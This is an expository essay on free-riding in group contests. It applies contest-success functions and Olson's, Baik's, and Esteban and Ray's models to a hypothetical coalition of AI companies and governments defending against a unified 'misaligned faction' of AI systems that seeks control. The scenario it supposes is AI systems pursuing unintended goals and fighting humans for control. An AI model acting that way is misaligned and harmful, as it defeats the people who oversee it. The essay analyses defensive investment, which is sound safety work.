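# Free-riding within coalitions that face a single unified adversary

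## What group contests are and why allies free-ride

A group contest is a conflict in which sides spend resources to win a prize, at least one side consists of several independent decision-makers, and nobody recovers what they spent, whoever wins. Examples include wars between alliances and lobbying battles between industries. Members of a side share the benefit of winning, so each has a reason to contribute less and rely on the others' contributions, which economists call free-riding. An opponent that decides as a single party has nobody to free-ride on, so a coalition that faces one may lose some of its advantage in numbers.

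In a simple example, ten actors each hold a tenth of the relevant resources (computing power, money, skilled people). Nine are AI companies or governments whose AI systems do what their developers intend. The tenth is a misaligned faction, meaning one or more AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and act together as one party. The nine together hold nine times the faction's resources, but each decides alone how much to spend on defence, so they may use only part of what they have.

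### Contests, odds and prizes

The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions, with examples that run from elections and lawsuits to patent races and civil wars. To get from spending to odds, economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's total effort into its probability of winning. In the simplest version, a side's probability of winning is its share of all the effort. If the coalition's members spend X between them and the opponent spends Y, the coalition wins with probability

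X / (X + Y)

A party that spends as much as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one that spends three times as much has a 75 per cent chance. A party's payoff is its probability of winning times the value it puts on the prize, minus the cost of its effort.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, review other formulas, including some in which the odds depend on the difference between the efforts instead of their ratio, some that allow a draw, and an extreme one in which the side that exerts more effort is certain to win. They suspect that the ratio form, of which the share formula is the simplest case, is popular largely because it is easy to work with. A conclusion that holds only under the share formula is therefore somewhat suspect.

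As an invented example, suppose that the nine members and the faction each have 10 units of resources and value winning at 50 units. Each member spends 2 units and the faction spends 6, so by the formula the coalition wins with probability 18/24, or 75 per cent. If one member spent a third unit, that probability would rise to 19/25, or 76 per cent. The extra percentage point is worth only half a unit to that member, so it keeps the unit. But each of its eight allies would also have gained half a unit, so the nine together would have gained 4.5 units from the one spent.

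The faction faces the same choice. A seventh unit would raise its chance of winning from 25 to 28 per cent, which is worth 1.5 units to it, so it spends the unit. The contrast is partly due to the formula, under which an extra unit changes the odds more for the side that has spent less. But the coalition's failure does not depend on this, because a single decision-maker acting for all nine would have counted the whole 4.5 units and spent.

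The efforts in this example are not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of efforts at which no party can do better by changing only its own. The member would do better still by cutting its effort from 2 units to 1, and the faction might then want to change its own spending. When economists predict behaviour in a contest, they nearly always predict the equilibrium, and finding it for nine against one takes more than this arithmetic.

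The kind of prize also matters. Every member of the winning side enjoys a public prize in full, however many members there are, but they must divide a private prize. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, stress that "public" and "private" are relative to the group, so a prize can be public among the winners even if the losers get none of it. They also point out that most real prizes are mixtures. A movement for political autonomy may want independence, which all its supporters enjoy, and control of natural resources, which they must divide.

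In the nine-against-one case, not losing control to the faction looks close to a public prize, while market share and influence in the world afterwards look private. The distinction is easy to miss when membership is fixed, because each of nine members has the same stake in a public prize worth 50 to each as in a private prize of 450 split equally. If a tenth ally joins, the public prize is still worth 50 to each member, but an equal share of the private prize falls to 45.

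### Olson's argument

The standard explanation of why the member in the example keeps its unit comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it. Social scientists had commonly assumed that they would, much as one person acts on a personal interest. But a member gives up everything it contributes and receives only part of the benefit. The rest goes to the other members, whether or not they contributed.

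Olson's model case was a competitive industry. All the producers want a higher price, and they could get one by cutting output together. But a producer that cuts its own output bears the lost sales alone and barely moves the price. The same producers might all gain from a tariff, and for the same reason none of them wants to pay for the lobbying. Olson then considered the nation state, which looked like the hardest case for the theory because citizens often feel intense loyalty to their country and practically all of them benefit from defence and policing. Yet Olson observed that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

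By the same argument, a member keeps contributing only while its own share of the group's extra gain exceeds the extra cost. With nine equal members that share is a ninth, so a member buys another unit of defence only if it brings the group more than nine times its cost. Members don't buy units that would return between one and nine times their cost, such as the third unit in the example, which returns 4.5. Allies' contributions reduce a member's own spending further, since a member that already benefits from their defence has less reason to buy more.

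Olson thought a sensible member of a large group would free-ride even after seeing that the coalition would collapse if everyone reasoned the same way, because nobody would notice one missing contribution or change plans because of it. In a smaller group, the others do notice and may stop contributing too. A member that foresees this may keep contributing. "He might; or he might not," wrote Olson, who considered the outcome indeterminate.

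Nine companies or governments can roughly monitor one another, and if one stopped spending on defence, the others would be noticeably affected. Olson's prediction that a group provides itself with nothing unless it has coercion or separate rewards for contributors applies to groups in which no single contribution is noticeable. Smaller groups, he argues, may well provide some of what they need, but normally less than the amount that would serve them best, unless members share the cost of each extra unit in the same proportion as they share its benefits.

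### Group size and unequal burdens

Olson drew two further conclusions, and one can hold without the other. The first, known as the group-size paradox, is that a larger group may further its common interest less successfully than a smaller one. With more members, each usually gets a smaller share of the benefit and so stops contributing sooner.

Olson stated this claim in two ways that are not equivalent. In one place he says that a larger group falls further short of its own optimal level of provision, and in another that it furthers its interests less. These differ because a coalition of twenty could miss its optimum by more than a coalition of five and still put more total effort into the fight. Pecorino (2025) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Group size paradox* that a larger group has "a more difficult time" providing itself with a public good, which fits either reading.

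The difference is crucial in a contest because a group's odds of winning depend on its members' total effort. Esteban and Ray accept that each member tends to contribute less as a group grows, but they deny that this must weaken the group. Whether it does depends on how public the prize is and how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, the same two factors that *Contests between Groups* (2024) identifies. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, add that Olson's claim is clearly right only for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share them. They note that defending a border costs roughly the same however many people live behind it.

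Olson's other conclusion is that the member that values the common good most tends to bear more than its share of the cost, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. That member buys as much as it wants for itself. The smaller members then already have more than they would have bought on their own, so they buy nothing. The large member gains little from threatening to cut its contribution, because the others know it would suffer most from the cut. Olson allowed that the result is softened somewhat because paying for the good leaves the large member poorer and more careful with its remaining income, while the members that got it free are better off and can want more of it. By "exploitation" Olson meant only a mismatch between benefits and sacrifices, not a moral judgement.

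Free-riding can be extreme in group contests. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, analyse a contest between two groups whose members may help or sabotage their own side. In the equilibrium without sabotage, only the member of each group who values the prize most makes any effort.

Unequal burden-sharing and weak total effort do not always occur together. Suppose one large company pays for a coalition's whole defence and eight small ones pay nothing. If three more small companies join and also pay nothing, the large company still bears the whole burden, but the coalition is no weaker than before. If instead all the members are identical and must divide the prize, none is large enough for the others to exploit, but each newcomer shrinks everyone's stake, and total effort may fall. Olson even expected a group with one very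 interested member to get closer to what it needs, in most cases, than a group of equals, so an alliance that looks unfair may be better defended for that reason.

### Three meanings of underinvestment

"Underinvest" needs a yardstick, and a coalition can fall short by one measure while passing another.

- A coalition may spend less than its united benchmark. This is what the coalition would spend, and how often it would win, if one decision-maker acted for all its members. Free-riding directly causes this kind of shortfall.
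- It may spend less than its opponent.
- It may spend too little to win, in the sense that it is more likely to lose than to win. Where defeat would be permanent, even odds are a very low bar, and the members might reasonably want 99 per cent.

Suppose nine allies acting separately spend 20 units in total, half the 40 they would spend as a united coalition. If the opposing faction spends 5, the allies still win four times in five.

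A coalition can also outspend its opponent and still have poor odds. Jia and colleagues describe contest functions that give one side an edge in turning effort into a chance of winning. If spending stays at 20 for the coalition and 5 for the faction, but each unit of attack counts for as much as six units of defence, the coalition wins with probability 20/50, or 40 per cent. A coalition that does not value the prize very highly might also spend exactly what a single decision-maker would have chosen for it, and lose to an opponent that values the prize more.

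Much of the AI safety literature defines underinvestment by yet another standard, the level of investment that would be best for society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that developers invest too little by this standard partly because they can free-ride on one another's safety work. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues similarly about robustness, whose benefits spread across many parties while the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows a deployment or pays for standby capacity.

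The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may lack sufficient incentive to prevent many potential harms from AI because those harms fall on third parties. This can also cause a shortfall, but it is not free-riding among allies. Putting one decision-maker in charge of nine companies would not fix it, since that decision-maker could neglect outsiders just as easily.

Whether investment is too low or too high can depend on the benchmark. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it does not receive all the value its safety work creates.

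### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate the united benchmark exactly only in a model, because only there do they know what the prize is worth to each member and how effort affects the odds of winning. These models rely on strong assumptions. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, lists the usual ones: pure self-interest, full rationality and correct beliefs about what others will do. Laboratory experiments test these assumptions. The experimenter sets the prize and sees each person's effort directly, whereas an observer in the field sees only performance, which also depends on ability and luck. Subjects usually spend well above the predicted amount, so the models do not reliably predict how much people free-ride. How far laboratory results apply to companies and states is a separate question.

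Military budgets are good evidence of how real allies with a great deal at stake share the burden. They are much weaker evidence of whether the allies spend too little in total, since nobody observes what the alliance would have spent under one government. Money is also an imperfect measure of effort. Jia and colleagues note that military capacity on the battlefield is what counts in a war, and that labour and arms are only inputs to it.

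The outcomes of wars are some evidence of whether a coalition spent enough. But each side chooses its effort based partly on the other's strength and its own prospects, so it is hard to tell how much spending affected the result. The conduct of AI companies and governments comes closest to the nine-against-one case. We can observe what each of them now contributes to a common defence, but not how much would be enough, because no such coalition has yet had to fight a misaligned faction for control.

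## How free-riding weakens a coalition against one opponent

In the simplest model of a coalition facing a single opponent, the number of allies does not affect the coalition's chance of winning if each ally decides independently. Nine such allies are as likely to win as one would be without the other eight. This result depends on assumptions, some of which look wrong for AI companies and governments.

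Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, analysed contests of this kind between groups of different sizes. "Rent-seeking" is economists' term for spending resources to capture a benefit instead of creating one. In their basic case, the groups are equally wealthy and their members are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. Sheremeta cites their paper for the assumption, still the most common, that a group's strength equals the sum of its members' efforts.

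### Deriving the equilibrium

Suppose that the prize is public, each member of the coalition values winning at v, and the opponent values it at V. A unit of effort costs 1, whether it is a party's first unit or its hundredth, which economists call constant marginal cost. All the parties choose at the same time, and no member can commit another to anything. The members spend X between them, the opponent spends Y, and the coalition wins with probability X / (X + Y). A member that spends x itself can then expect a payoff of

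v × X / (X + Y) − x

One more unit from any member raises the coalition's chance of winning by about Y / (X + Y)², so it is worth vY / (X + Y)² to each member. Members keep spending until this falls to 1, the cost of the unit. The opponent does the same calculation for its own chance of winning, which another unit raises by about X / (X + Y)². In equilibrium, therefore,

vY = (X + Y)² and VX = (X + Y)²

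The right-hand sides are identical, so vY = VX. In other words, the two sides' efforts are in the same ratio as v and V, and the coalition wins with probability

v / (v + V)

Substituting this back into either condition gives total effort of vV / (v + V), which the two sides split as follows:

X = v²V / (v + V)² and Y = vV² / (v + V)²

None of these formulas includes the number of members. A member's gain from another unit depends on the coalition's total, so all members with the same v want the same total. If the others have already reached that total, the last member adds nothing. If a tenth ally joins and contributes 5 units, the other nine cut their combined spending by exactly 5.

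The model also doesn't determine how much each member contributes. If the equilibrium total is 25, one member might contribute all of it or nine might contribute about 2.8 each, and in both cases no member would gain by changing only its own contribution.

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, show that this holds for a wider class of models. They say the group-size paradox holds strictly if adding a member with the same valuation as the rest lowers a group's chance of winning, and weakly if it lowers that chance or leaves it unchanged. Here the chance stays the same, so the paradox holds only weakly. They contrast such results with the view of the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that no army in a modern battle had beaten one twice its size.

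### Nine against one

If each of nine members values winning at 100, a single decision-maker acting for all of them would value it at 900, and the same formulas apply with 900 in place of v. The table gives the results for an opponent that values winning at either 100 or 900.

| Opponent's value of winning | Coalition | Coalition spends | Opponent spends | Coalition wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Divided | 25 | 25 | 50% |
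| 100 | United | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 900 | Divided | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| 900 | United | 225 | 225 | 50% |

The divided coalition spends less than a third of what it would spend if united when it faces the first opponent, and only 4 per cent when it faces the second.

An opponent might have the higher value because it would keep the whole prize, or because attack takes fewer resources than defence. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves a version of the contest in which the parties' unit costs differ, and the solution depends on each party's value divided by its unit cost. An opponent that values winning at 100 but whose unit cost is a ninth as high therefore behaves exactly like one that values it at 900.

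Disunity lowers the coalition's chance of winning by 40 percentage points in both halves of the table, but the drop varies with how much each side values winning. The odds of winning, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are 9v to V for a united coalition and v to V for a divided one, so disunity always divides them by nine. The drop is largest, at 50 percentage points, when each member values winning at a third of what the opponent does. The united coalition then wins 75 per cent of the time and the divided one 25 per cent.

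When the members value winning much more than the opponent does, free-riding can greatly raise the coalition's chance of losing even though its chance of winning falls only a little. If each member values winning ten times as much as the opponent does, the divided coalition wins 91 per cent of the time and the united one 99 per cent, so the divided coalition is about eight times as likely to lose.

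### How the opponent responds

When a coalition breaks up, its opponent's best level of spending also changes. The opponent's best reply to a coalition effort of X is √(VX) − X. This rises until X reaches a quarter of V, where the two sides spend equally, and then falls. The opponent needs to spend very little against almost no defence, while further spending against a very strong defence gains too little to be worthwhile.

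When the opponent values winning at 100, a united coalition spends 81 against the opponent's 9 and wins 90 per cent of the time. If the members started deciding separately while the opponent stayed at 9, they would cut their total to 21 and still win 70 per cent of the time. But attacking is much more rewarding against a defence of 21 than against 81, so the opponent raises its effort. In the new equilibrium, each side spends 25 and the coalition wins 50 per cent of the time. Half of the 40-percentage-point loss comes directly from free-riding, and the other half comes from the opponent's response to it.

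The opponent that values winning at 900 responds in the opposite way, by spending less when the coalition divides. Both sides spend 225 while the coalition is united. If the opponent kept spending 225 after the coalition divided, no member would spend anything, because the first unit would return less than half its cost. But the opponent has no reason to spend 225 against nothing, so it settles at 81 while the coalition spends 9, which gives the coalition a 10 per cent chance of winning instead of none.

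An opponent may therefore spend less either because the coalition has become too strong to be worth attacking or because it has become so weak that a small attack is enough.

### Only the keenest member pays

Allies rarely value victory equally. *Effort Levels in Contests*, a 1993 article by Kyung Hwan Baik, later reprinted as Baik (2001), shows that with constant marginal cost, only the member or members who value victory most contribute.

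Suppose one of the nine members values winning at 200, while the other eight and the opponent each value it at 100. The keenest member spends 44 units, the opponent spends 22, and the coalition wins two times in three. One more unit of spending would then bring the keenest member exactly one unit of expected benefit and each of the others only half a unit, so the others spend nothing. Baik (2023), in *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, explains that the less keen members expect total effort to be large enough from their own point of view.

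This is the most extreme form of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. The member with the highest valuation keeps an average payoff of 89 after subtracting its contribution, or 44 per cent of its valuation. Each of the others contributes nothing and gets 67, or 67 per cent of its valuation. Lee and Song's *Optimal Group Contest* also describes the highest-valuation members in this model as exploited by the rest.

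The stakes of the other eight therefore don't affect the outcome. If their valuations rose from 100 to 199, the coalition would spend no more than before. The united benchmark would rise a lot, so underinvestment relative to it would get worse. A new ally changes the result only if it values winning more than every existing member does. The coalition then becomes stronger, and the new ally does all the spending.

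As Olson expected, a group with one very interested member can do better than a group of equals. Replacing one of nine identical members with someone who cares twice as much about winning raises the group's chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent, even though the other eight stop contributing.

### When budgets run out

The member that values winning most may not have enough resources to spend as much as it would like. Suppose three members value winning at 100, 80 and 60 and have 10 units each, while their opponent values winning at 100 and has no budget limit. The first member would spend 25 units if it could, but it has only 10 and spends them all. The second member then finds it worthwhile to add 9.75, and the third still spends nothing.

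In general, a member contributes only after every keener member has run out of resources. Budget limits spread the burden more evenly but weaken the coalition. It spends just under 20 units instead of 25, and its chance of winning falls from 50 to 44 per cent.

Budget limits also apply to the opponent, and they may matter more there when nine face one. The coalition in the original example has nine times the faction's resources, but the base model leaves this out, so an opponent that cares enough can spend 81 or 225 units.

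Suppose instead that each of the ten parties has 10 units and values winning at 100. The united coalition is unaffected, since it needs only 81 of its 90 units and the faction only 9 of its 10. Against a divided coalition, the faction would like to spend about 25 units but has only 10. The members together spend about 22 in response and win 68 per cent of the time. If the faction valued winning at 900, it would still have only 10 units, and the coalition would win 68 per cent of the time if divided and about 89 per cent if united. Disunity still lowers the coalition's chance of winning by around 20 percentage points, but its advantage in resources now protects it from the worst results in the table.

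Very high stakes can eliminate free-riding. If every party values winning at 1,000 units or more, which is at least a hundred times what it owns, even a selfish member wants the coalition to spend all 90 units. Everyone then contributes everything, and the divided coalition wins 90 per cent of the time, as a united one would.

This is a hopeful result for a fight over survival, but it depends on members recognising the stakes and losing no more by contributing their last unit than their first. I wouldn't expect the second condition to hold exactly, because a company that handed over its last unit of computing power would have none left to run its business.

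### Members who would rather lose

Some members may be worse off if their own side wins. Baik and Lee give the example of regions competing to host an airport, which brings jobs to some residents of the winning region and noise to others. In a defensive coalition, a company might be in this position if victory came with rules that would close its main business. In Baik and Lee's model, such members can sabotage their own side, and each unit of sabotage cancels a fixed amount of the side's effort.

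Suppose that, in the nine-against-one contest where each side spends 25 units, one unit of sabotage cancels one unit of the coalition's defence. A saboteur would have to spend 25 units to wipe out the defence, and doing so would remove a 50 per cent chance of a coalition victory that the saboteur doesn't want. This is worth doing only if that victory would leave the saboteur more than 50 units worse off. Partial sabotage is never the best choice, because each further unit lowers the coalition's chance of winning by more than the last one did.

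The same calculation gives a threshold of 90 against a united coalition that spends 81 and wins 90 per cent of the time. A divided coalition is therefore easier to wreck from within, because it has less defence to cancel.

Baik and Lee solve for the equilibrium when both sides contain such members. If the keenest supporter and the bitterest objector on each side have equally large stakes, the result depends on how effective sabotage is:

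- If a unit of sabotage cancels half a unit of effort or less, nobody sabotages and only the keenest supporters spend.
- If it cancels two units or more, only the bitterest objector on each side spends anything, and the two sides in effect compete to lose.
- Between these values, no equilibrium exists in which every party settles on a definite amount.

A disaffected member can also help the enemy directly. In Baik's model, a coalition member may want the opponent to win more than any of the opponent's own members do. The opponent's members then contribute nothing and free-ride on the defector, so the contest is between two members of the same coalition.

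### A prize that the winners must divide

With a private prize, each new ally makes winning worth less to the others. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) models two allies fighting a single opponent over a prize worth V. The opponent keeps the whole prize if it wins, but the allies split it equally if they win. Substituting V/2 for v in the base formulas gives the paper's equilibrium, in which the allies together spend V/9 and the opponent spends 2V/9, so the allies win one time in three.

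With n allies, each one's share is V/n. The coalition spends V/(n + 1)², the opponent spends n times as much, and the coalition wins with probability

1 / (n + 1)

Three allies win a quarter of the time, and nine win a tenth. The table's figures for an opponent that values winning at 900 apply exactly to this case, because a prize of 900 divided among nine allies is worth 100 to each. A tenth ally would lower the coalition's chance of winning from 10 to about 9 per cent, so the group-size paradox holds strictly here.

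The allies' own payoffs understate the damage from free-riding. Two allies acting as one party would win half the time and expect V/4 between them after subtracting their effort. Acting separately, they win a third of the time but expect 2V/9 between them, only a ninth less, because they put in less effort. The opponent's expected payoff rises from V/4 to 4V/9. Two allied companies fighting a rival for a market may care only about their own small loss, but if outsiders also depend on the coalition's victory, the fall in its chance of winning is a better measure of the harm.

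### When the opponent is divided too

A misaligned faction counts as one party only while its parts act together. Suppose the opponent that values winning at 900 is really nine AI systems that each value their joint victory at 100. If they stop acting together, they free-ride on one another just as the allies do, and the opponent behaves like a party that values winning at 100. A divided coalition's chance of winning then rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

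The result is quite different if the opponent splits into rivals that each want to win alone. Díaz-García and colleagues give a solution for any number of separate contestants. When every unit of effort costs 1, a contestant with value v wins with probability 1 − T/v, where T is everyone's total effort. T is the number that makes these probabilities add up to one. A coalition with a public prize counts as one contestant, with a value of 100 if it is divided and 900 if it is united.

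When the coalition faces two rival factions instead of one, each valuing winning at 100, its chance of winning falls from 50 to about 33 per cent if it is divided, but only from 90 to 89.5 per cent if it is united.

Disunity can also attract new opponents. Another faction enters only if it values winning at more than the existing contestants' total spending. That total is 50 when the coalition is divided and 90 when it is united, so a faction that values winning at 70 would enter only if the coalition were divided.

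These figures probably overstate the danger from rival factions. In this formula, everything one faction spends to beat the other also lowers the coalition's chance, but real rivals might weaken each other and leave the coalition better off.

### Which assumptions matter

Some of the assumptions affect only the size of the loss. The general formula that Sheremeta uses raises each side's effort to a power r before calculating the shares, and a lower r makes the outcome depend less on effort. The two sides' efforts stay in the ratio v to V, but the coalition's odds become that ratio raised to the power r. If r is a half, the opponent with a value of 100 loses to a united coalition 75 per cent of the time instead of 90, and disunity lowers the coalition's chance of winning by 25 percentage points instead of 40.

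At the other extreme are contests in which the side that spends more is certain to win. Baik et al. (2001), in *Bidding for a group-specific public-good prize*, show that such a contest has no equilibrium in which every party bids a fixed amount, so the parties have to randomise. If only the member who values the prize most bids on each side, the standard solution for two bidders gives a united coalition a 94 per cent chance of beating the same opponent, 44 percentage points more than a divided one.

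The number of allies makes no difference only if other assumptions also hold. One is that efforts add up, so that ten people working for an hour achieve as much as one person working for ten hours. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's result requires that spreading the same total effort over more members doesn't change the group's strength, and that doubling everyone's effort doubles that strength. If a group gains strength from spreading its effort more widely, an extra member can help.

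Another assumption is that spending doesn't change how much a member wants the prize relative to everything else it could buy. Riaz, Shogren and Johnson, in *A General Model of Rent Seeking for Public Goods*, drop this assumption by letting members value a private good as well as the public prize. Members still free-ride, but they cut their own effort by less than a full unit for each unit an ally adds. An ally's contribution leaves the others better off, and they use part of the gain to buy more of the prize. Larger groups therefore make more effort in total, and so do wealthier ones.

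The model also leaves out fights over the spoils, which would lower the value of winning, and it assumes that members choose once and cannot punish each other. But constant marginal cost is probably the least realistic assumption for companies and governments, which have other uses for their best engineers and computing power and would give up the least valuable of those uses first. If marginal cost rises, nine members sharing the work can give up less in total than one member doing it alone, so the number of members begins to matter.

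## When a larger coalition wins despite free-riding

Suppose each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last, so that supplying x units places a burden of x²/2 on a member. One member supplying nine units bears a burden of 40.5, whereas nine members supplying one unit each bear 4.5 in total. Members of a large coalition still free-ride, but each supplies some effort because the first units burden them so little.

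The cost elasticity is the percentage rise in marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort, when effort rises by 1 per cent. It is zero when marginal cost is constant, the assumption under which nine independent allies win no more often than one. In the x²/2 example it is one, so doubling a member's effort doubles the cost of its next unit.

### Esteban and Ray's model

Esteban and Ray combined rising marginal cost with a prize that can be partly public and partly private. If a group of n members wins, each member gets

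w = λP + (1 − λ)M/n

The prize has a public component worth P and a private component worth M, which the members split equally. λ measures how public the prize is, from zero (wholly private) to one (wholly public). Any number of groups may compete, and each group's probability of winning equals its share of the total effort.

A member keeps adding effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost. If p is the group's chance of winning, T is everyone's total effort and c′(x) is the cost of one more unit to a member already supplying x, this first-order condition is

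(1 − p) × w / T = c′(x)

Adding members changes both sides of the equation. If the prize has a private component, more members divide that component, which lowers w. But a larger group can reach the same total with less effort from each member, which lowers c′(x).

Suppose a group competing for a wholly private prize grows by 1 per cent. Each member's stake falls by about 1 per cent, so, before anyone else reacts, each member cuts its effort until its marginal cost has also fallen by 1 per cent. If the cost elasticity is two, members cut their effort by half a per cent and the group's total effort rises. If the elasticity is a half, they cut their effort by 2 per cent and the total falls. If it is one, the cuts cancel the growth in membership and the total stays the same.

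With a mixed prize, each member's stake shrinks more slowly. Let θ be the public component's share of what a member gets from winning, and a the cost elasticity. A group's chance of winning then rises with its size when

a > 1 − θ

If the elasticity varies with effort, it is enough for its lowest value to satisfy this condition. In particular:

- If the elasticity is above one, larger groups win more often however private the prize is.
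- If it is exactly one, the same holds, except that size makes no difference when the prize is wholly private.
- If it is between zero and one, larger groups win more often when enough of the prize is public. The closer the elasticity is to one, the smaller the public component needs to be.

Olson's prediction that larger groups do worse holds at every group size in two cases: when the prize is wholly private and the elasticity is below one, and when marginal cost is constant and the prize is at least partly private. Esteban and Ray at one point name only constant marginal cost with a wholly private prize, which belongs to both cases, but their formula shows that the prediction holds throughout both.

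The first of their three propositions compares large and small groups within the same contest. The second shows that the same condition applies when one group gains members and every other party adjusts its effort. The second is the relevant one for a coalition deciding whether to admit a tenth ally.

With a mixed prize, growth can hurt a coalition at first and help it later, because the public component makes up a growing share of each member's stake. Suppose victory is worth 50 units to each member plus an equal share of a 450-unit pool, a lone opponent would get the full 500 units, and the cost elasticity is a half. A coalition of one wins 50 per cent of the time and a coalition of nine only 42 per cent. Beyond nine members, each new member raises the coalition's chance of winning, but it needs 81 members to get back to 50 per cent.

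Esteban and Ray also offer informal evidence against Olson. They argue that if small groups were stronger, people seeking government money would organise in very narrow lobbies, and rulers would have no reason to divide their enemies. The second point is weak, since dividing an enemy usually stops its parts from fighting on the same side.

### Nine against one when costs rise

The model gives simple odds for n equal allies facing one opponent of a single member's size, meaning one with the same costs and the same value of winning, v. The allies supply X between them, so each supplies X/n, and the opponent supplies Y. If marginal cost is effort raised to the power a, the equilibrium conditions are

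vY / (X + Y)² = (X/n)^a and vX / (X + Y)² = Y^a

Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives the coalition's odds, X/Y:

n^(a/(1 + a))

A single decision-maker acting for all the allies would count the benefit of each unit of effort n times, which raises the coalition's odds to n whatever the elasticity. With a wholly private prize, each ally's stake is only 1/n of the opponent's, so the odds are n^((a − 1)/(1 + a)) for a divided coalition and n^(a/(1 + a)) for a united one. In *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018) derive a general formula for two groups of any size. When one group has a single member, their formula gives the same odds for a divided coalition.

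The table applies these formulas to nine allies. The percentages are calculations from the model and not measurements of real coalitions.

| Cost elasticity | Public prize, divided | Public prize, united | Private prize, divided | Private prize, united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 90% | 32% | 68% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 68% | 81% |
| 10 | 88% | 90% | 86% | 88% |
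| No limit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a public prize, raising the elasticity of marginal cost from zero to one recovers 25 of the 40 percentage points of win probability that the coalition loses by being divided. If each party values winning at 100 and x units cost x²/2, each of the nine allies supplies 1.4 units. An ally facing the opponent alone would supply 5, so the allies are free-riding heavily. Together they still supply 13 units, three times the opponent's 4.3.

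The coalition remains well short of its united benchmark of 27 units. It also loses 25 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, which is a big difference if defeat is permanent.

Adding allies helps a divided coalition much less than coordination would. At an elasticity of one, the coalition's odds grow with the square root of its membership, so a tenth ally raises its chance of winning from 75 to 76 per cent. A divided coalition would need 81 members to win 90 per cent of the time, as nine united allies do. At an elasticity of two, it would need 27.

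These results do not depend on the odds being exactly proportional to effort. If the odds are instead proportional to effort raised to a power r, as in the general formula Sheremeta uses, the coalition's odds are those above raised to the same power. With r at a half and an elasticity of one, the divided coalition wins 63 per cent of the time and the united one 75 per cent, and a larger coalition still does better. The calculation doesn't carry over to contests in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts, such as those in *Difference-form group contests* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2025).

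### Winning more often and being better off

A coalition that wins more often may still leave each member worse off. Esteban and Ray's third proposition is that members of larger groups expect a higher payoff when the prize is wholly public and a lower one when it is wholly private. With a private prize, members of a larger group save some effort, but this never makes up for their smaller shares.

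Suppose nine allies and one opponent compete for a private prize of 900, with a cost elasticity of two. The allies win 68 per cent of the time, but each expects only 67 units after subtracting the cost of its effort. The opponent expects 226, even though it usually loses, because it would keep the whole prize. If one party replaced the nine allies, it would win only half the time but expect 375. A company competing alone might therefore reasonably refuse to admit allies, even if they would make victory more likely.

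A public prize removes this conflict. With an elasticity of one and a stake of 100 for each party, a lone defender expects 37.5 units, while each member of a divided coalition of nine expects 74. If the prize is partly public and partly private, the effect of growth on members depends on the group's size, but once the group is large enough, further growth benefits them, however small the public part.

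Mayoral and Ray (2022), in *Groups in conflict*, use the distinction between odds and payoffs to explain which ethnic groups fight. In their theory, a leader on each side sets everyone's effort to maximise the average payoff, so there is no free-riding within groups. A small group that rebels over a private prize will probably lose, but it may fight anyway because its chance of winning is high relative to its share of a peaceful division.

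Mayoral and Ray tested this on a worldwide dataset of ethnic conflict from 1960 to 2006. Group size alone had no significant relationship with how often a group was in conflict. But where a group's homeland had abundant oil, their measure of a private prize, smaller groups fought more. Where people lacked political and civil rights, their measure of a public prize, the relationship shifted towards larger groups fighting more. These results support the idea that the kind of prize changes how group size affects conflict. Because the dataset records how often groups fought, the results are not evidence that larger groups win more often.

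### What makes marginal cost rise

Esteban and Ray give separate reasons why money and time become harder to contribute as a group gives more. The marginal cost of money would be constant if a group could borrow unlimited funds at a fixed interest rate. But lenders usually limit what they will lend, especially if they know the borrower may spend it on lobbying. The group then has to use its own funds and give up increasingly valuable uses of that money. Time also becomes scarcer as the group spends more of it, because there are only 24 hours in a day.

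Marginal cost should therefore rise faster for poor groups, which find it harder to borrow and make more of their contributions in time rather than money. Esteban and Ray expect battles over job training or welfare to involve large groups, and those over tariffs or taxes on the rich to involve small ones. By the same reasoning, a large AI company that can easily raise capital may face a nearly constant marginal cost for anything that money can buy quickly. Its marginal cost is more likely to rise steeply for experienced security engineers, whom it would have to take off other work.

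The coalition also needs each member's marginal cost to depend on that member's own effort. If nine companies buy chips in the same tight market, the price depends on how much they buy in total, so spreading the purchases over more buyers saves nothing and the larger coalition loses its advantage.

The coalition's chance of winning also depends on the opponent's costs. The table assumes that the opponent faces the same rising marginal cost as each ally. Under that assumption, in the example with an elasticity of one, the coalition would win 75 per cent of the time even if every party's stake rose from 100 to 10,000. But if the opponent could buy every unit at 4.3, its marginal cost in that example when stakes are 100, the same rise in stakes would reduce the coalition's chance from 75 per cent to about 23 per cent, because each ally's next unit would keep getting more expensive while the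 opponent's would not.

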